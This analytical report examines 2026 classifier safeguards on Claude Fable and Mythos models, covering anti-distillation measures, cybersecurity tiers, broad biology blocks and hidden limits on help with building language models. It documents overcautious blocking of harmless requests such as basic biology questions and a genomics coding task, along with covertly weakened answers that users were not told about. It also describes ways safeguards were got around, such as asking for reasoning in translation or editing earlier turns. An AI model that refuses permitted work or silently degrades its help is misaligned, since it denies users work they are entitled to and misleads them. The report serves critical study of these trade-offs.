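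An evaluator with a long list of questions might also set off a trap meant for copiers, through the number of questions alone. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes such a trap, tested it on 500 simulated harmless sessions of 50 questions each. It reports false triggers in 1.3% of them at one threshold and in none at a higher threshold of 0.6. Part of the suspicion score grows with the number of questions, reaching 0.07 after 50. At the same pace, it would reach 0.7 after 500, which is above the higher threshold.

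### Protecting the model's reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and copiers want this reasoning more than the answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a news report, gives Anthropic's figures on how much the full text helps them. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. A provider can therefore make copying less rewarding by showing customers only a summary, but copiers then try to get the model to reveal the full reasoning.

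Anthropic has built a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to copy its models through their answers. By October 2026 it covered several of the company's main models, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It has blocked, for example, requests that Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it between particular tags. New API accounts also can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with the newest models, as copiers had done to make repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits and, since September, pay for blocked requests.

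Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens (pieces of words) they extract. Anthropic can presumably count only the distillers it has recognized, so the reduction isn't the same as the classifier's recall.

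The February report contained no error rate. In October, Anthropic put the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of its safeguards against biological weapons. It is not entirely clear what the figure refers to, because 许 gives it for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, while Khilar cites it in connection with banning accounts, often less than two hours after they join a campaign. The difference matters to the people affected, because a mistaken ban cuts off all further answers rather than just one.

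Suppose the false-positive rate applies to requests and is exactly 0.1%, and that recall is 99%. About 9% of flags will be correct if 100 of every million requests are attempts to extract reasoning, and about 91% if 10,000 are. Distillation may well be closer to 10,000 per million, since copiers need enormous numbers of answers and Anthropic reports turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A flag for distillation could then be much more trustworthy than a flag for weapons research from an equally accurate classifier. This is a guess, because Anthropic has published neither the base rate nor the recall.

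Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier blocks a very small share of legitimate requests. Flags that count as correct may also harm some people. A safety researcher studying whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer needs the same text as someone trying to copy the model. A developer trying to find out why an AI agent went wrong sometimes needs it too.

### Government warnings and the dispute over copying

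Google has also reported such a campaign, which used more than 100,000 prompts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named. They believe that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which cannot be right because Anthropic released that model in September 2025. This may be a drafting error, and the main accusation doesn't depend on it.

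The agencies advise providers to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, and for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. A research group with a new grant and a deadline would fit the second description. The agencies also recommend "subtly" altering the answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. As with partial compliance, a wrongly suspected user may not notice, and an evaluator might publish test results for a model that ordinary customers never get.

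Copiers are moving towards methods that leave less to detect. Khilar mentions a later campaign that relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 56 per account. Because real customers wrote these requests, their wording may contain no trace of the copying. A company can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. The buyer then sends the provider no requests to classify, and Martindale, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), considers this route much harder to close than direct attacks.

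Martindale reports that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. The accusations also met some scepticism in the West. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Some critics argue that American companies trained their models on other people's writing and can hardly complain when others learn from those models. Defenders of the ban reply that a customer who accepts the terms of service has made a promise, while a company that reads public web pages has not.

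Anthropic has a stake in the matter. It competes with the companies it accuses and cites their copying as an argument for the limits on chip exports to China that it has long supported. But distillers are also paying customers, and Anthropic says turning them away has cost it meaningful revenue.

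## Cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5

Copying a model takes thousands of answers, which gives the provider time to notice a pattern. In cybersecurity, a single good answer can be enough for a break-in, so the provider has to judge the exchange before the answer is complete. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it wanted to offer the public a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

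### One model in two forms

Anthropic released the model under two names on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers, went to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. Other organizations can now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. At launch, both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so customers who passed the vetting did not pay extra for the model without cybersecurity classifiers.

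When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic argues that this is a far better experience than a refusal. Fallback is not automatic in the API, so the developer documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, tells companies to plan for refusals.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi judges Fable 5 to be very obviously the best model, setting aside drawbacks such as the fallback to Opus 4.8 on a wide range of biology questions. Most customers can also set the fallback aside because their requests rarely trigger a classifier, but a security professional can't. If the classifiers flag most of her work, she is mainly using Opus 4.8 even when she selects Fable 5.

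Anthropic said that Fable 5 would perform effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. The company estimated at launch that fallback would occur in under 5% of sessions, but that figure is an average over all users and all three subjects, and the rate was much higher for some kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the fallback rate varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test, so a ProgramBench score from those tests reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

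The safeguards also have a drawback for people whose requests no classifier flags. Anthropic keeps all traffic with these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Some independent testers still withheld their confidential test questions.

### The June withdrawal and the July return

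Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models and required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

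On 26 June, the government let some vetted US organizations resume using Mythos 5, the less restricted model. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported this figure, which is the recall for one technique. The figure doesn't measure how many other dangerous requests the classifier catches or how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more.

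If Anthropic's account is right, this was a bad trade for programmers, who got more interruptions so that Fable 5 would stop doing something Haiku 4.5 could also do. The government may have seen the technique's success on a harmless task as an early warning that it could work on harmful ones. Anthropic says the technique only reached into the safety margin, which exists to absorb such failures. Outside organizations, including a US government centre, have tested the safeguards and found them strong, though Anthropic does not expect them to be perfect.

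Security professionals had complained in June, too. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports their frustration that simple tasks such as analysing code triggered the filters. They said the filters reacted to keywords, and some critics gave this as a reason not to use the model at all. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems, not word lists. But a professional whose harmless request fails after she types "exploit" can't tell which kind of filter stopped it, and Campbell and colleagues found that other models refused more often when such words appeared.

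Anthropic had expected the frustration. It made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model and said it was accepting false positives to make the model's other abilities widely available. This decision most benefited users who wanted the model for something other than security, while security professionals dealt with the false positives.

Many users thought the model was less intelligent when it returned. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that outside testers showed within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's policy was to notify users of every fallback, but the notices apparently did little to help people connect worse answers with the switch to Opus 4.8.

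### Four tiers of use

After the return, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. It has four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Intended response of Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request |
| High-risk dual-use | Breaking into a system to test its defences, writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy |
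| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to understand it, training courses | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

The scheme does not cover fraud without malicious software, cheating in games, or getting around website tests for bots. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

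The tiers sort actions by how much more they help attackers than defenders. This reduces guesswork about motives, but Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also regularly use some of the prohibited techniques in the top tier. For example, they move data out of a network or avoid antivirus software to test whether their own defences would detect it. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because real attackers use them often and they can do great harm.

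The system administrator from the beginning of this report can ask Fable 5 about a known flaw in her web server and get help installing the patch, since both are benign uses. If she asks for a working exploit to check whether the patch succeeded, her request is in the high-risk tier and goes to Opus 4.8, as would a criminal's request for the same exploit. The scheme is designed to block both requests, so hers would not count as a false positive.

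This also affects how to read Anthropic's recall figures. For Fable 5.1, an updated model released in September, Anthropic tested the classifiers on examples from the two upper tiers and got near-perfect recall. In that test, "harmful" includes the daily work of testers whom companies hire to break into their systems. The score can't show that the classifiers distinguish these testers from criminal attackers, because they are supposed to block both.

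The low-risk tier is the least predictable for users, who can't tell from the published list what will happen to their requests. Whether a request for a particular scan or test succeeds may depend on how clearly harmless it looks.

### Screening in two stages

To decide whether Fable 5.1 may answer, a probe screens all traffic and a language model judges whatever the probe flags as related to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company trained this language model on examples of forbidden exchanges, altered to resemble the attacks that worried it most, and then repeatedly added new attacks generated by automated systems. It put most of the weight on long tasks in which an AI model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. Many programmers now also use AI models for such tasks.

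The second stage never sees an exchange that the probe lets pass, so the recall of the whole system can't be higher than the probe's. To miss little, the probe has to pass on a lot of harmless material. The second stage then has to clear most of it:

share of harmless requests blocked = share the probe passes on × share of those that the second stage blocks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 out of 1,000,000 harmless requests are about security. The probe sends 95% of the security requests and 1% of the others to the second stage, or 19,000 and 9,800 requests. The second stage then wrongly blocks 10% of the security requests it receives and 0.1% of the others, or 1,900 and about 10. The overall false positive rate is only 0.19%, but a harmless security request has a 9.5% chance of being blocked, compared with about one in 100,000 for other harmless requests. Measuring how much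 the system hinders defenders would therefore require the false positive rate for security requests alone.

Anthropic's usual measure of unnecessary refusals doesn't show how often customers will be stopped, because Anthropic ran the tests without the production classifiers. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests on sensitive subjects that Anthropic sent through the API, and 0.34% of those in the Claude app. These figures describe only the model's own responses. The classifiers can still block a defender's harmless request that the model would have answered.

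Anthropic's tests suggest a reason not to leave the decision to the model alone. Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a model released in the summer. A criminal could therefore gain by falsely claiming permission if only the model decided. A separate classifier can give such claims less weight, but then an honest tester's explanation also helps her less.

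### Finding flaws in source code and in compiled programs

Searching for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system, is the hardest task to place in the tiers, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Anthropic has already changed its rule on these searches once.

In July, Anthropic aimed to block only "high-uplift" searches, meaning searches for flaws that other widely available models would not find. This is reasonable, since blocking Fable 5 achieves little if a criminal can get the same result elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A model that revealed the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have helped an attacker a great deal, but revealing it today would not help him because every scanner already detects it.

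But to apply this rule, a classifier must predict something it cannot learn from the request or the user. Someone who uploads a program and asks for flaws does not yet know what flaws it has, let alone how many other models would find them. The classifier can at best guess from signs such as the difficulty of the code, and the right label can change when a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic drew a clearer line with Fable 5.1. Everyone may use the model to search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that run on a computer. Anthropic regards searching binaries as more commonly an offensive technique, because a company normally has the source code of its own software, while an attacker often has only the finished program. The rule doesn't depend on the user's explanation, and a classifier can usually tell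 from the request whether the material is source code or a binary.

Anthropic concedes that some honest users are on the wrong side of this line. A hospital checking a medical device it bought may have no source code because the manufacturer keeps it secret. A researcher looking for flaws in commercial software to report them may also lack the source code, as may a company that has lost the code for an old program. These users often need help more than someone with the source code does, since a binary is harder to read.

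The classifier also has to distinguish analyzing malware, which Anthropic lists as a benign use, from looking for flaws in compiled programs. Malware usually arrives as a compiled program, so an analyst finding out what it does may study it in much the same way as someone looking for a flaw in it. If the classifier confuses the two, it will block people responding to an attack.

Attackers can also benefit from the requests the rule permits. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, including many web servers, so an attacker can ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in it, just as a volunteer who maintains it can. Neither is allowed to use the model to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

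Anthropic's capability tests give some support for drawing the line there. Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards, so they compare what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw in open-source software, share of attempts | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Turned such a flaw into control over what the program does, number of cases | 4 | 13 | 17 |
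| Wrote a full exploit for flaws in an older version of Firefox, out of 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

The three models found flaws about equally often, but the Mythos models were much better at exploiting them. Letting the public search source code with Fable 5.1 thus seems to add little to what Opus 5 already offered, while letting it write exploits would add a lot. (Finding any flaw is a crude measure, as one model's flaws may be more serious or harder to spot than another's.)

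The November models weaken this argument. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Under the July rule, those would be the flaws to keep from the public. However, Mozilla reports that it found flaws in Firefox at roughly twice the rate with Mythos 5.2, and defenders without access to Mythos would like to do the same.

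### Fewer blocks in later versions

Anthropic measured the effect of its changes in Fable 5.1 on two samples of real traffic. The first consisted of conversations about finding vulnerabilities, which a language model sorted by purpose. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive conversations than Fable 5 did, and about as many as Opus 5. The second consisted of sessions that a language model identified as purely defensive, drawn from general cybersecurity work with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the remaining difference to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

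Real traffic makes this better evidence than invented prompts would be. But the grader had to judge whether a session was defensive from the conversation alone. The sample therefore probably excludes professionals whose permitted work resembles an attack, and the improvement may not extend to them. It would also exclude people who stopped using Claude because of the blocks.

The clearest estimate of how much the safeguards hinder ordinary programming comes from comparing the two forms of the model. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The safeguards are the likely cause because the underlying model is identical, and paddo reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to them in a footnote to its results. According to paddo, the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

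If the points are percentages of tasks solved, about one task in 20 failed because of the safeguards. The safeguards may have interrupted more tasks than that, since Opus 4.8 can complete some of the tasks it takes over. A benchmark of technical tasks also overstates the loss for someone who uses the model to write letters. Still, this figure is more informative than the share of sessions with a fallback, because it measures what the customer loses.

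Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic was responding to commercial pressure as well as complaints about fairness. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions.

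Anthropic then reported another reduction with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. In early testing across the Claude app and two of its tools for working with agents, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1, and blocks on all subjects by about 55%. If both 60% reductions applied to the same user, someone who had met 100 cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5 would now meet about 16:

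100 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 16

This is only a rough guide, because the first figure applies to some users and counts interventions per session, while the second comes from early tests. Neither shows how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Blocks could become rarer because the classifier makes fewer errors, because Anthropic permits more, as it did with source code, because blocked users have left, or because the classifier misses more attacks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which would rule out the last explanation.

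Customers whose cybersecurity requests are still flagged may now lose more than before, because Fable has improved with each version while the model that answers those requests has stayed the same. According to Pogorelec, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, whereas flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Fable's price has fallen, however. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, again the same as Mythos.

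Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without vetting each user for the Cyber Verification Program. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches, which a person then reviews. Because Anthropic limits what customers can do with the model, it has less need to work out why they want it. But the product is for customers with a Claude Enterprise plan. A volunteer who maintains free web server software is unlikely to have one, even though thousands of companies may depend on her finding flaws before attackers do.

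## Biology requests to Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and most chemistry questions, which went to Opus 4.8 instead. This was broader than the block on cybersecurity, where Anthropic tried from the start to let Fable 5 do some ordinary work. Anthropic expected the biology block to produce a great many false positives and accepted them, then narrowed the block two months after the release.

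### Why Anthropic blocked almost everything

On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said this might no longer be enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at practical scientific work.

One of Anthropic's tests involved adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into a patient's cells. Mythos 5 had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished variants from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The Mythos models did better than specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic points out that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict,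 so predicting it is still far from designing a working virus.

In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic treats the model without safeguards as able to help produce known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of the company's threshold for new weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

Biology requests are hard for a classifier to sort by purpose because medicine and weapons can require the same work. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who asks how to isolate such a toxin may want to make a drug or a poison, and the laboratory steps could be identical.

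Professional language doesn't establish a request's purpose either. US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which would employ trained scientists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The phrase "could have supported" leaves open what the scientists intended.

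A classifier that only recognizes biology is much easier to build than one that tells these people apart. Anthropic says waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, so it released the model with the broad classifier and kept working on a narrower one.

### Harmless requests that triggered the block

Osmani, in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, lists several requests that went to Opus for no good reason, including "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, a statistics calculator for clinical trials, code with a variable named DNA and a question about Claude's favourite lobe-finned fish. Osmani suspects that the government's export-control review led Anthropic to make the filter more sensitive. That can't be the original reason for the biology block, because Anthropic announced the block three days before the government imposed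 the controls.

The block also affected people who were not asking about biology. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes an attempt to rewrite salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data, in another programming language. Patro had already converted several of the laboratory's other programs with Opus models. This time, Patro wrote a detailed plan with instructions for testing, but Fable 5 immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Although the task was software engineering, a description of a genomics program inevitably contains many biological terms.

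A user can trigger a block with text she didn't write. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. After a fallback to Opus, the conversation stays there until the user switches back, and the same material may then trigger the classifier again. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped mid-task.

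Researchers had complained about earlier Claude models too. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of DNA with a fixed length) the same week it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

### What independent testers measured

A small outside test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how broad the block was. It used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

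The classifier seems to have hardly distinguished a lesson on natural selection from a question about viruses. The results don't establish that it treated school biology as more dangerous than virology, because with only 15 questions per subject, a gap at least this large between the two would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) mentions only "a high rate of refusals", especially on those subjects. The figure of nearly 100% probably depends on which questions a tester asks, since seconds0 found no blocks on computer security and some virology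 questions got through.

The results for other tests vary just as widely:

| Test | Material | Share that triggered a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, high-school biology | 15 exam questions | 100% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many subjects | 9% |
| Intelligence Index | Ten tests combined | About 8% |
| GDPval-AA | Realistic work tasks | 2% |
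| MMLU, mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 exam questions | 0% |

All of these tests used the same model within weeks of its launch. Much of the variation comes from how much biology each test contains, as a simple formula shows:

fallback rate = share of biology requests × block rate for biology + share of other requests × block rate for other requests

Suppose the classifiers block 95% of biology requests and 0.5% of all others. Someone who asks about biology in 1 of every 100 requests would have a fallback rate of about 1.4%, while a biologist who asks about it in 80 of every 100 would have a rate of about 76%. The 8% rate for the Intelligence Index applies to a user who asks the same mixture of questions as the index, so it is a poor guide for either of them.

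Vals AI found the same effect when it ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, then recalculated the results with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Opus 4.8 must have supplied the correct answers to about 38% of the questions.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks, because a flagged question with a short answer counts as a whole task but adds very few tokens.

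### How Anthropic revised the classifier

Anthropic spent several weeks on the revision. It first added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on which content to allow and which to block. As a hypothetical example, a rule that blocks all questions about a bacterium might be changed to allow explaining a patient's test result but still block instructions for growing the bacterium.

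Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. It then produced new training data based on the rules and retrained the classifier. It tested whether the classifier still flagged harmful and dual-use research while letting more harmless requests through. The new version went live in Anthropic's apps and API on 6 August. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

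Most of the improvement came from narrowing the safety margin. Anthropic describes requests as falling on a spectrum from clearly benign, through very likely benign and dual-use, to clearly harmful. The classifier blocks everything past a threshold on that spectrum. At launch, the threshold was set far on the benign side, so that even a classifier error would rarely let a dangerous request through. The revision moved the threshold closer to the dual-use requests.

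Moving the classifier's threshold alone would have reduced false positives but increased false negatives. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is also better at distinguishing benign requests from dual-use ones when the differences are subtle, which could reduce one error without increasing the other. Some harmless requests still fall within the margin. A smaller margin would not help the vaccine researcher, because Anthropic places her work among the dual-use requests it intends to block.

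### What the 85% leaves out

In Anthropic's testing, the revision reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of fallbacks before or after, or the share of biology requests that still trigger one.

It also didn't describe the requests in the test, and their makeup matters a great deal. Suppose the old classifier blocked every biology request, while the new one blocks all professional research but only about 5.6% of everyday questions. The reduction then depends on who is asking:

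| 1,000 biology requests | Fallbacks before | Fallbacks after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 everyday, 100 professional | 1,000 | 150 | 85% |
| 500 everyday, 500 professional | 1,000 | 528 | 47% |
| All professional | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how an average of 85% could include no improvement for the people who use biology most. Judging by Anthropic's description, the gains went mainly to people asking about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and to doctors and nurses with clinical questions.

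The 85% reduction counts all fallbacks, correct or not, so it isn't a reduction in the false positive rate. It also doesn't measure false negatives. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no recall for either version. If the old classifier missed one dangerous request in 1,000 and the new one misses one in 100, ten times as many would now get through. Anthropic could still report an 85% reduction, because dangerous requests are so rare that the extra misses would hardly change the total number of fallbacks.

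A narrower block may also be easier to evade. When the classifier blocked nearly all biology questions, rewording a dangerous question as a medical one achieved little, because medical questions were blocked too. Since August, attackers have had a reason to try this rewording. Anthropic says it requires its classifiers to resist such attempts, but its announcement includes no measurement of how well the new one resists them.

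### Professional biology after the revision

Fable 5 still sent requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic's help page doesn't recommend Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, Axios reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This figure probably refers to the August improvement, since a second reduction of exactly the same size is unlikely. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that refusals "remain frequent" on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity.

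That same month, Anthropic said its biology classifier was among those with the lowest false positive rates. These rates do not count the dual-use requests that Anthropic intends to block.

Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong biology safeguards. Anthropic published figures on how much less often this version blocks requests, but none for biology alone. The company directs organizations doing biomedical research to Mythos, which they can apply to use through its Life Sciences Verification Program. As of December 2026, therefore, a professional biologist without verified access can't count on Fable for her main work.

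### Who paid for the early release

The best argument for Anthropic's choice is that nobody lost a model they already had. If the alternative was to make everyone wait, the broad block gave Fable 5 to programmers and lawyers weeks or months earlier, while biologists could go on using Opus 4.8. Blocking too little could have contributed to an epidemic, and Anthropic could not have undone that by retuning the classifier.

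The block was also short for people with everyday questions. The government's intervention kept Fable 5 offline for much of June, so users of Anthropic's own products were subject to the broad classifier for less than six weeks in all.

Researchers have reason to see it differently, because they lost time on failed requests, as Patro did, and could not use the new model while colleagues in other fields could. The launch post also advertised biological abilities that the public could not use. Anthropic's scientists had preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time, and the company's protein designers had sped up parts of their work roughly tenfold. The gap between Fable and the fallback model may therefore have been especially large for the people the classifier sent to the fallback most often.

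Opus 5 has made the loss smaller. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 points on Artificial Analysis's index and Fable 5 scored 60. Opus 5 also answers biology questions without falling back to another model. But Anthropic chose it for flagged biology requests because it has less biological ability than Fable 5, so it can't replace Fable 5 for researchers who need that ability.

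The block also did little for safety in the easiest cases, since any textbook explains natural selection. Anthropic could reply that it had no classifier ready that reliably separated such questions from dangerous ones. The two sides would mainly have to agree on whether it could have built one by June, which outsiders can't check. The later revision took only several weeks, which suggests that a short delay might have spared many users the worst of the block. That delay would have made little difference to the researchers whose work is still off limits in December.

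Some of these researchers can use other companies' models instead. In September, bede.im gave several models a question about removing human DNA from patient samples, which makes the DNA of microbes easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model with stronger safeguards than Opus 5, refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered. A molecular biologist gave its answer 75%, and gave 85% to the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download. This was only one question, and the biologist had also written it. The result doesn't show that those models could help anyone make a weapon, but researchers didn't need Opus 5.5 for this piece of ordinary laboratory work.

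## Anthropic's limits on help with building language models

Fable 5 also had a limit on helping people build large language models. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it did not intend to tell users when this limit applied, although it did notify biologists whose questions went to a weaker model.

### From hidden limits to visible ones

In the launch post of 9 June, Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback caused by the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It disclosed a fourth area only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Fable 5 would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced language models). Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), distributed training infrastructure (which divides training among many processors)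 and the design of chips for machine learning.

Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, and the user would see nothing unusual. Anthropic could weaken the answer by changing the prompt before it reached the model, by adding steering vectors (lists of numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction), or by lightly retraining a small set of the model's internal values. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The launched version did not increase those signs. In describing the limits, Anthropic did not say how much worse the answers would be.

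Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. An organization in that small group could still lose a lot. If the group made up 0.1% of organizations and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of its requests would get weaker help:

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

If its members sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%.

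Criticism began within hours of the launch. Late the following evening, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would openly go to Opus 4.8 instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The government's export controls took the model offline the next day, so the public could have used the version with hidden limits for at most about three days.

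### Why Anthropic wanted a limit

Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose models carry similar risks but who might lack comparable safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic wanted a technical barrier as well, because contracts do little to stop people who are willing to break them.

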